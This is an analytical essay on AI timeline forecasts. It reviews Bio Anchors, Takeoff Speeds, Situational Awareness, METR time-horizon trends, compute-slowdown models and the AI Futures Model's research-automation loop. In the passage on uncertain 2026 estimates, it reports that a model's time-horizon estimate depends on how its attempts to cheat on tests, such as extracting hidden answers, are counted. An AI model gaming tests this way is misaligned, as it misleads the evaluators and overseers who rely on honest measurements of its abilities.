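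The grades for algorithms are less certain than the others because the threefold rate is only one of many estimates. If the true rate is closer to the 2.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments, Cotra's error was much smaller. If it is tenfold, Aschenbrenner's figure was too low as well.

The accuracy of Aschenbrenner's compute forecast also depends on which models are counted. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew by about 0.6 OOMs a year, slightly faster than he expected. But most of the best models used much less compute than the record holders, and their compute grew by less than 0.2 OOMs a year. Capabilities kept rising anyway, largely because of reasoning training. This fairly counts as the unhobbling he expected, but he didn't say how fast such gains would come, so they could have made up for almost any shortfall in compute.

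### Two versions of the correction

Alexander's retrospective attributes Cotra's late date to effective compute growing faster than forecasters expected, at 10.7 times a year rather than 3.6. He draws on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which uses newer measurements from Epoch AI. But Crox gives different figures, 2.5 times a year in the original model and about 12 times in reality.

The two measured rates nearly agree. Both multiply threefold progress in algorithms by the growth in physical compute, which Alexander puts at 3.6 times and Crox at about 4. Using Epoch AI's latest estimate of 5 for physical compute would give 15. The forecast rates are harder to reconcile. In Alexander's explanation of his own numbers, 3.6 is the measured growth of physical compute, so he probably gave it as the forecast by mistake.

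The arithmetic supports this. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to the threshold as about 12 OOMs. At the two rates he gives, covering it takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 and 2032, both earlier than Cotra's median of 2052. Growth of 2.5 times a year would take 30 years to cover the same distance, which gives 2050, much closer to her forecast.

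The two accounts also differ on the original dates for Takeoff Speeds. Alexander gives a median of 2043 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially all cognitive work), while Crox gives about 2040 for full automation of the economy. The dates probably differ because 2040 comes from a single run of the model with every input set to Davidson's best guess, while 2043 is the median of many runs with varying inputs. When inputs are uncertain, these two methods usually give somewhat different results.

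Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. At least for Davidson's model, this understates the error in the compute forecast. The next table applies Davidson's growth rates to the 12-OOM distance and replaces one input at a time with Alexander's measured value.

| Corrected input | Growth in effective compute | Years for 12 OOMs | Date, from 2020 |
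|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× a year | 30 | 2050 |
| Physical compute | 4.7× a year | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms | 5.8× a year | 16 | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7× a year | 12 | 2032 |

The error on algorithms is larger than the error on physical compute, but only by two years. Using Gundlach and colleagues' rate instead of the threefold rate would make the error on physical compute larger. The calculation is rough because it assumes constant growth and leaves out feedback from AI research.

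### Do corrected inputs vindicate the method?

Alexander thinks the history of Bio Anchors is encouraging for forecasters. He argues that, with two growth rates corrected, the 2020 model gives a date that seems reasonable in 2026. He adds that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers.

That leaves out half of what Crox did. He also lowered the threshold for full automation, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a reduction by a factor of 5,000. Separately and together, the two changes have these effects:

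| Change to Takeoff Speeds | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows as training gets more expensive. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, his conservative scenario reaches it in about 2035, and his average is 2030. With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, the model's date for full automation is late 2034.

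The new threshold depends on a judgment about existing models. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and that they had used roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes 6 OOMs, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10³². Crox had some evidence for the 2.5% figure, such as METR's RE-Bench, where models of that time matched human researchers over about four hours of work. But he admitted that the figure is hard to ground in data, and gave a range of 1% to 10%. The 6 OOMs are a guess too. In his conservative scenario he makes the gap 8 OOMs, which raises the threshold to 10³⁵.

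Updating the 2023 threshold is reasonable, and probably better than keeping it, but it means the 2030 date comes partly from a new guess. The more accurate growth rates were also measured after the fact. Using them would have changed the old forecast, but the new forecast has yet to predict anything difficult.

Some of Crox's interim predictions can soon be tested. In his aggressive scenario, AI can automate all tasks by the end of 2026. That prediction has almost certainly failed. In his central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research and development by then. The nearest published figure is from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's research and development work. That is above 20%, but it counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, not work that AI can automate, and Anthropic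 used its own models to do the rating. Crox also expected the data centers behind the best models of 2027 to cost around $10 billion, and has since agreed that this was probably too low.

Progress so far also doesn't show whether the compute threshold for transformative AI is right. Training compute grew by 3.2 OOMs between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and threefold algorithmic progress per year adds about 2.5 over the same five years. If transformative AI was 12 OOMs away in 2020, developers had covered nearly half the distance by July 2025. But they would have covered the same 5.7 OOMs if it had been 9 or 15 OOMs away.

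Alexander argues that the choice of anchor makes little difference because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and the model gives almost the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. But that only means the middle guess is close to the average. If the middle guess is wrong by several orders of magnitude, the extremes won't correct it.

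The effect of such an error depends on the growth rate. A threshold that is wrong by three orders of magnitude moves the forecast date by more than seven years if growth is 2.5 times a year, but by about three years if it is 10.7 times a year. The dates in recent forecasts would therefore spread out again if growth slowed before developers reached the threshold.

Alexander also says we can rule out the anchor based on tasks lasting seconds, because current models can already do such tasks without being transformative. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training, while METR's is how long a task takes a skilled person. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token, which is about the shortest horizon possible, and the best of them can now do some tasks that take a person 16 hours. If anything, this is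 evidence that training with quick feedback produces more capable models than Cotra's longer-horizon anchors suggest, and that the compute threshold for transformative AI may be lower.

### What the critics of Bio Anchors got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach. He saw no reason why the number of operations in a brain or in evolutionary history should be a good guide to the compute an AI developer needs. He also expected new methods to change the relationship between compute and capability, making a calculation based on 2020 methods irrelevant. He thought researchers would find better methods before the 2050s if the existing ones were going to take that long. If pressed, he said, he would call Cotra's timelines too long.

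Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction, though only the arrival of such AI would settle it. His prediction about new methods is harder to grade. Alexander sees one relevant change since 2020, the move to reasoning models in 2024, and doesn't think it was the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. But the rate of progress on the ECI more than doubled, and a forecaster who relied on training compute would have missed it. Even so, the evidence fits Cotra's picture better than Yudkowsky's, because developers applied reasoning training to the same kind of language model, and the best models still depend on enormous amounts of compute, even though the way developers use it has changed a lot.

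The objection to the anchors themselves still stands. Multiplying rough guesses can work surprisingly well, but only if every guess is roughly right. If five factors are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. Averaging has the same limitation, because it reduces random error but doesn't help if all the anchors are irrelevant.

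Cotra also had a lot of freedom in choosing her inputs. At least one early reader put personal guesses into the same spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, compared with Cotra's 2052. The model therefore mostly helps users work out the consequences of what they already believe. Some critics also suspect that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if a better figure for algorithmic progress had led to a startling date. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had very little research on algorithmic progress to choose from. No public evidence settles the matter, although her decision to assume slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured did push the date later.

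The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mainly an elaborate way of assuming that chips would keep improving, since enough decades of cheaper compute would make even the evolution anchor affordable. This criticism has mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because recent growth came more from spending, longer training runs and algorithms than from cheaper chips. Nostalgebraist also noticed that Cotra had spent little time on her forecast of algorithmic progress and had based it on a single paper about image recognition. That forecast turned out to be the input with the largest error.

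Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made the most useful criticism. He thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also pointed out that she used single numbers for the rates of progress in chip prices and algorithms. Her final range was therefore too narrow, because it reflected uncertainty about the threshold much more than about growth. According to Alexander, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

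A simple calculation supports Hobbhahn. Suppose Cotra had kept Davidson's rate for physical compute but, because so little was known about the rate of algorithmic progress, let it range from 1.3 to 3 times a year. Covering 12 OOMs would then take 16 to 30 years, giving dates from 2036 to 2050. Combined with her uncertainty about the threshold, this range would have put more weight on dates before 2036.

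### Situational Awareness after two years

Aschenbrenner made many more predictions that have come due. Nathan Delisle checked his growth rates after one year and found them roughly supported, with individual models up to about half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Two broader reviews followed in 2026. The later one, from mid-year, rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Both reviews relied heavily on Claude for research, so they are more useful as lists of claims to check than as verdicts.

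The clearest success was in forecasting investment. Aschenbrenner expected AI spending to climb quickly toward a trillion dollars, and spending has exceeded his projections.

Situational Awareness also predicted that models would outperform college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. Reviewers called this prediction on track because of high benchmark scores, which newer models have since beaten. The prediction holds for many tests, but Hong's trial of the newest models on Epoch AI's own work casts doubt on whether it holds for whole jobs.

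Aschenbrenner's worst prediction in Situational Awareness was that open-source models would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose parameters anyone can download, scored about 5 ECI points below the record set in June, or about four and a half months of progress at the recent rate. His defenders point out that the best models are still closed. But his case for treating algorithms and model weights as national secrets depends on a lead much longer than a few months. This also matters for compute-based forecasts, because if rivals can catch up within months using far less compute, having the most compute gives a developer only a short lead.

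The reviews are out of date on revenue. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March the most generous estimate was $60 billion, and reviewers counted the forecast among his clearest misses. Reuters later reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026), and The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026). Together the two companies had passed $100 billion at about the time he predicted. If the prediction was about a single company, neither had reached it. The figures are annualized and come partly from unnamed sources, but by August the forecast was fairly accurate for the industry as a whole.

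The central prediction of Situational Awareness, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, has a little over a year left. It will be hard to grade even then, because Aschenbrenner set no test for it. Models already write much of the code at leading developers, but people still choose the research questions and judge the results. Whether that counts as doing a researcher's job depends on how much of the job is coding. Davidson at least specified percentages that one could try to measure, although nobody has measured them well.

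## How slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can do

The length of tasks AI can complete, called its time horizon, has been measured for models going back to 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses that record to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Under its rule, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, this implies delays of four to seven years for some milestones. The rule is a sensible starting point, but time horizons have since grown faster than it allows. The size of the delays also depends on the untested assumption that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.

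### From two equations to one rule

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here *Y* is METR's 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation is a standard one from the economics of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is the compute a developer spends on experiments, and *k* is a constant. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

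$$g_A = k\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

(Growth rates here are logarithmic, so they add up as OOMs do.) If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at the point where its top and bottom grow equally fast, which means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives the growth rate of the time horizon:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

The elasticity γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If final training runs and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at its rate, *g*_R, and the result is

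$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

This is the proportional rule, provided γ doesn't change. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has stayed constant, because OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Within the model, both growth rates can be constant only if γ is, which makes *F* a power law.

The paper's estimate of 0.454 for γ and an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β imply that the horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute. In OpenAI's history, the ratio has been about 1, which is reasonably close.

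The result depends most on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips. It also matches the most pessimistic case in the earlier example of a spending freeze.

The model also omits the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust to a change in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at some months while compute grows quickly, and somewhat longer in a slowdown. If λ and β were both 1 and compute growth fell from 3.5x to 1.5x a year, algorithmic progress would take about eight months to fall halfway to its new rate. The first effects of a slowdown would therefore be milder than the rule implies.

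### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Model families with different algorithms should have lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points across several benchmarks.

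A single shared slope explained most of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark (R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, which left the largest model with the least data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which raised the R² to 0.949. At the resulting elasticity, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The largest model's lower ratio of data to parameters could also explain part of the weaker ECI gain between the two largest Llama 3.1 models.

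This is fairly weak support for the rule. Most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Two model families from 2024 are also too little evidence to tell whether the same slope holds for models that work on tasks lasting days.

The test also covers only one of the model's two equations. It shows how the horizon changes with training compute when algorithms stay the same, but not whether slower growth in experimental compute slows algorithmic progress. At the values above, almost half of the growth in the horizon comes from the effect of experimental compute on algorithms.

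The model implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. But the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement isn't strong evidence.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, assuming that the compute a dollar buys would keep rising as it did from 2018 to 2025. After 2030, they extended the growth rate of the final year. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, then more slowly.

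| Milestone | Version of the model | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Constant returns | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Constant returns | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Constant returns | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Diminishing returns | 7 years |

A simple formula shows why the delays differ so much. Suppose that horizon growth drops to a fraction *r* of its old rate, and that the old trend would have reached some milestone *m* years after the drop. The milestone then comes late by

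$$m\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

If *r* is one third, milestones due 1, 2 and 3.5 years after the drop come 2, 4 and 7 years late. (The one third is not from the paper, but it roughly reproduces the delays in the first three rows.) A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches a length of one month at a later date, and more of the remaining growth has to happen during the slow period.

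In the version with diminishing returns, γ falls as compute grows. This version fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² of 0.972). It also gives longer delays, because each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main delay estimates as a minimum if returns do diminish.

Adding human researchers as a second input changes the result very little. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor has twice the weight of compute in that version's research equation, but OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so most of the growth still came from compute.

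A weaker link between compute and algorithmic progress would matter much more. The next table applies the formula to a milestone due two years after compute growth falls to a third of its old rate.

| How algorithmic progress responds | Horizon growth compared with before | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All of it slows in proportion to compute | 33% | 4 years |
| Half of it slows in proportion to compute | 50% | 2 years |
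| It doesn't slow | 66% | 1 year |

In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms offsetting part of the effect. That is closer to the middle row.

### Time horizons sped up more than compute did

The forecast dates from November 2025, so later results can test it. Since OpenAI expected its compute to grow at about the old rate until 2028, the rule implied that horizons would stay close to their old trend in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that this trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast, made in January, was 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 hours for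 Claude Mythos Preview in May.

METR had already found signs of faster growth in January 2026, when it released *Time Horizon 1.1*, a new version of its estimates. The doubling times below are from METR, and the last column converts them into yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

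If the rule held, growth in R&D compute would have had to speed up about as much, to something like 17-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's R&D compute grew roughly 2.7-fold in 2025. A press report put the company's planned spending on model training in 2026 at just over $25 billion, compared with about $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025. If the two figures cover the same costs, compute would grow about fourfold, allowing for cheaper chips. Under the rule, task length would then double about every six months.

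The mismatch is smaller, but still there, among models from OpenAI alone, whose data the paper used. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, was 11.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Even that estimate implies that the horizon doubled about every four and a half months.

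Changes in how OpenAI divided its compute make the result harder to explain. The paper's appendix shows that shifting the balance between training and experiments has little effect if both grow equally fast or if their shares of compute match their returns. Only a tenth of R&D compute goes to final runs, so the second condition is far from met. The full equation would then predict slower horizon growth whenever final runs grow more slowly than experiments. That happened with GPT-5, which had a smaller final run, yet horizons grew faster than before.

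Reasoning training is the most obvious missing factor. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, attributes the faster growth to developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. The rule might then work again from a higher starting level. The paper's figures also leave out the compute that reasoning models use to answer.

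AI systems may also be helping developers more than the model accounts for. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Much of the evidence for that finding is not public.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the measure

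Some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks. In January, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which lowered its task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. But even 109 days is much shorter than the doubling time in the old trend.

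Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain the rest. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated these times in different ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

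Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In that analysis, difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which would have made growth look unusually fast.

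But growth stayed fast on longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, already past the flat stretch, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Fithian's result is perhaps a bigger problem for the forecast itself, because holding γ constant means assuming that each doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute.

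The newest estimates are too uncertain to settle how fast horizons grew in 2026. METR warns about measurements above 16 hours because only five of its tasks are that long. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden answers. METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

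OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest slower growth. *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This estimate is crude because each curve rests on two points and the March horizon lies outside the measured range. Still, it implies a doubling about every five months, not far from the six months that the rule gives.

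Naam uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict. The gap between the company data and METR's benchmark is large enough to support his first point. The slower growth is less certain because it is based on only a few months of data from one company.

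In November, METR published a broader set of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is still exponential on some capabilities, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

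The proportional rule therefore probably fails for 2024 and 2025 on METR's tasks, even after allowing for changes in the measure. It may be more accurate for ordinary research work, but there is much less data on that.

### What OpenAI's larger spending plans change

OpenAI has raised its spending forecasts several times since the paper came out. The September 2025 article that Whitfill and colleagues used has $350 billion in its headline. In February 2026, Reuters reported a total of $600 billion through 2030 (*OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030*). By July the total was $750 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and a presentation from the same month puts it at $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

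These totals are only partly comparable because the $856 billion covers computing power and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, including capacity to run models for users, while the rule uses only R&D compute. Reports from the same month can also differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes an early 2026 forecast of $665 billion for training and running models, nearly $440 billion of it for training.

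The yearly figures are more useful than the totals because the projected delay depends mainly on when growth slows and by how much. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes a press report that OpenAI expects to spend just over $25 billion on training in 2026, $121 billion in 2028 and slightly more in 2029. It expects spending to fall below $100 billion in 2030 (the text has "million", evidently a slip). The last column of the table below assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year.

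| Period | Growth in training spending | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | 2.2× a year | 3.3× a year |
| 2028 to 2029 | about 1× | about 1.5× |
| 2029 to 2030 | at most about 0.8× | at most about 1.2× |

OpenAI's plans still slowed compute growth sharply after 2028, although the total was much larger than before. In 2029, compute would grow at about a third of its old logarithmic rate. The July presentation may have changed this, but no yearly breakdown seems to be public.

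Extending the final year's growth rate indefinitely, as the paper does, would make the delays much longer. At 1.2-fold growth from 2030 on, a milestone due two years after the slowdown would come roughly ten years late instead of four. These longer delays seem to deserve little weight, because a fall in training costs in 2030 helps OpenAI project a profit for that year, and the company has repeatedly raised its forecasts.

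Larger budgets shorten the delays if the growth rates after 2028 stay the same. With horizon growth at a third of its old rate, later milestones would arrive about two years earlier if R&D compute ended up 2.4 times higher than the paper assumed, in line with the rise from $350 billion to $856 billion. They would arrive less than a year earlier if it ended up 1.4 times higher, in line with the rise since February. Both calculations assume that R&D keeps a constant share of the total.

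The higher starting point in 2026 matters at least as much. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours that METR reported in May. At one doubling every six months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month around the start of 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans. The paper's date of 2033 is therefore probably too late, even if its rule is right from now on. On OpenAI's own research tasks, a horizon of about two hours in October 2026 would reach a working month in late 2029 at the same rate, and a slowdown beginning in 2029 could add about two years.

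## Whether AI research done by AI could replace extra computing power

The proportional rule assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. If AI systems take over part of the research, algorithms could improve faster without extra chips. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic was also adding chips quickly, so nobody has yet seen research done by AI make up for a shortage of chips.

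### When the loop sustains itself

Better algorithms get more effective compute out of the same chips, which gives developers more capable models. Those models can do more research, which leads to better algorithms. Davidson's Takeoff Speeds already included this loop. The loop is limited because new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve and because testing them takes compute.

Suppose that a developer's chips stay fixed and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and does twice as much whenever efficiency doubles, the second doubling takes

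$$12 \times \frac{1.5}{2} = 9 \text{ months}$$

and the third takes less than seven. The loop sustains itself. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so the loop dies out.

The need for experiments has a similar effect. If research output is proportional to *L*^0.25 × *C*^0.75, where *L* is labor and *C* is experimental compute, doubling labor with the same compute raises output by only 19%.

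| Case, with chips fixed | Extra research each doubling needs | Extra research each doubling brings | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 1.5× | none | 13 years |
| AI researchers, no experiments needed | 1.5× | 2× | 3 years |
| The same, but ideas get harder faster | 2.5× | 2× | 8 years |
| AI researchers who need experiments | 1.5× | 1.19× | 8 years |

Even the loops that die out bring a 32-fold improvement five years sooner than human researchers would.

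In general, if each doubling needs 2^β times as much research as the last, and labor has the weight α, each doubling takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before. The loop sustains itself only if α is larger than β. Otherwise, long-run progress depends on new chips. When compute grows steadily at the rate *g*_C and AI does all the labor, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate of

$$g_A = \frac{g_C}{\beta - \alpha}$$

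With the numbers in the last row, that is about 3 times the growth rate of compute, compared with 1.3 times for a fixed human staff. Halving compute growth would still eventually halve algorithmic progress. The proportional rule can therefore still hold when AI does the research, but with a larger multiplier.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, put its own numbers on this loop in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from projections of the leading developer's compute and staff, then repeats four steps:

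1. Effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human and AI coders run experiments, as far as the available compute allows.
3. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth.
4. The results improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute.

The first milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary too.

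Nobody knows how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The model's threshold was originally based on an extrapolation of METR's time horizon and a guess about how long a horizon an automated coder would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, first guessed three years at 80% success. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

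The resulting date depends heavily on how the horizon grows. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that changing the parameter that sets whether successive doublings get easier could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The horizon also varies with the type of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts it at about 20 times METR's figure for large software tasks that are easy to check, while OpenAI's records of its own research imply a much shorter one.

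In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold. One is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling every five months of the part above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$\log_2 19 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date of about May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, would delay this by a year. (METR thinks the study understated the effect.) The other anchor is revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points at the leading developer. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company with an automated coder.

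All three anchors gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit that their existing views may have influenced those choices. All three anchors also depend on a guess about an endpoint nobody has observed.

Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed little, though it made the forecasting model account for the time needed to train a new AI model before better algorithms become useful, which slowed the later stages somewhat.

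With Lifland's December parameters, improvements in research taste alone usually aren't enough to sustain the loop. If coding and chips stopped improving after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last.

### How AI 2027's pace compared with events

AI 2027, published in April 2025, had superhuman coders arriving in March 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. The model behind it was too optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research. With comparable settings, the December 2025 model moved the arrival of superhuman coders from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower projected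 growth in compute and staff added about a year, and counting experimental compute as an input added about another. The rest came from new parameter estimates.

AI Futures Project has graded the scenario twice by comparing the pace of events with the story's. In early 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

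AI 2027's compute assumptions seem to have been more accurate than its other predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the first grading were about compute. Progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace when every prediction counted equally, but 58% to 66% when each category did, so the compute predictions were probably more accurate than the others. In August, the forecasters still considered the scenario's estimate that China had 12% of compute reasonable, though they said they had little data.

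The forecasters say their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become with the public, since the survey they had chosen showed no change. AI's contribution to research speed was also well behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. They had also expected China's government to consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had helped with the original timelines, found many of the scenario's events close to reality but moved its own median for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031 (*AI 2027 Update*, 2026).

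### How far labor can replace chips

The disagreement about compute largely comes down to how well extra labor can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

$$X = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *X* is research output. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labor can raise output only so far on a fixed number of chips. With the equal weights used here, the limit is a factor of 2 if ρ is −1, 4 if it is −0.5, and about 100 if it is −0.15. The last value is the AI Futures Model's median estimate, and its plausible range includes zero, where there is no limit. A small change in a number that is very hard to measure can therefore decide whether compute stops the loop early.

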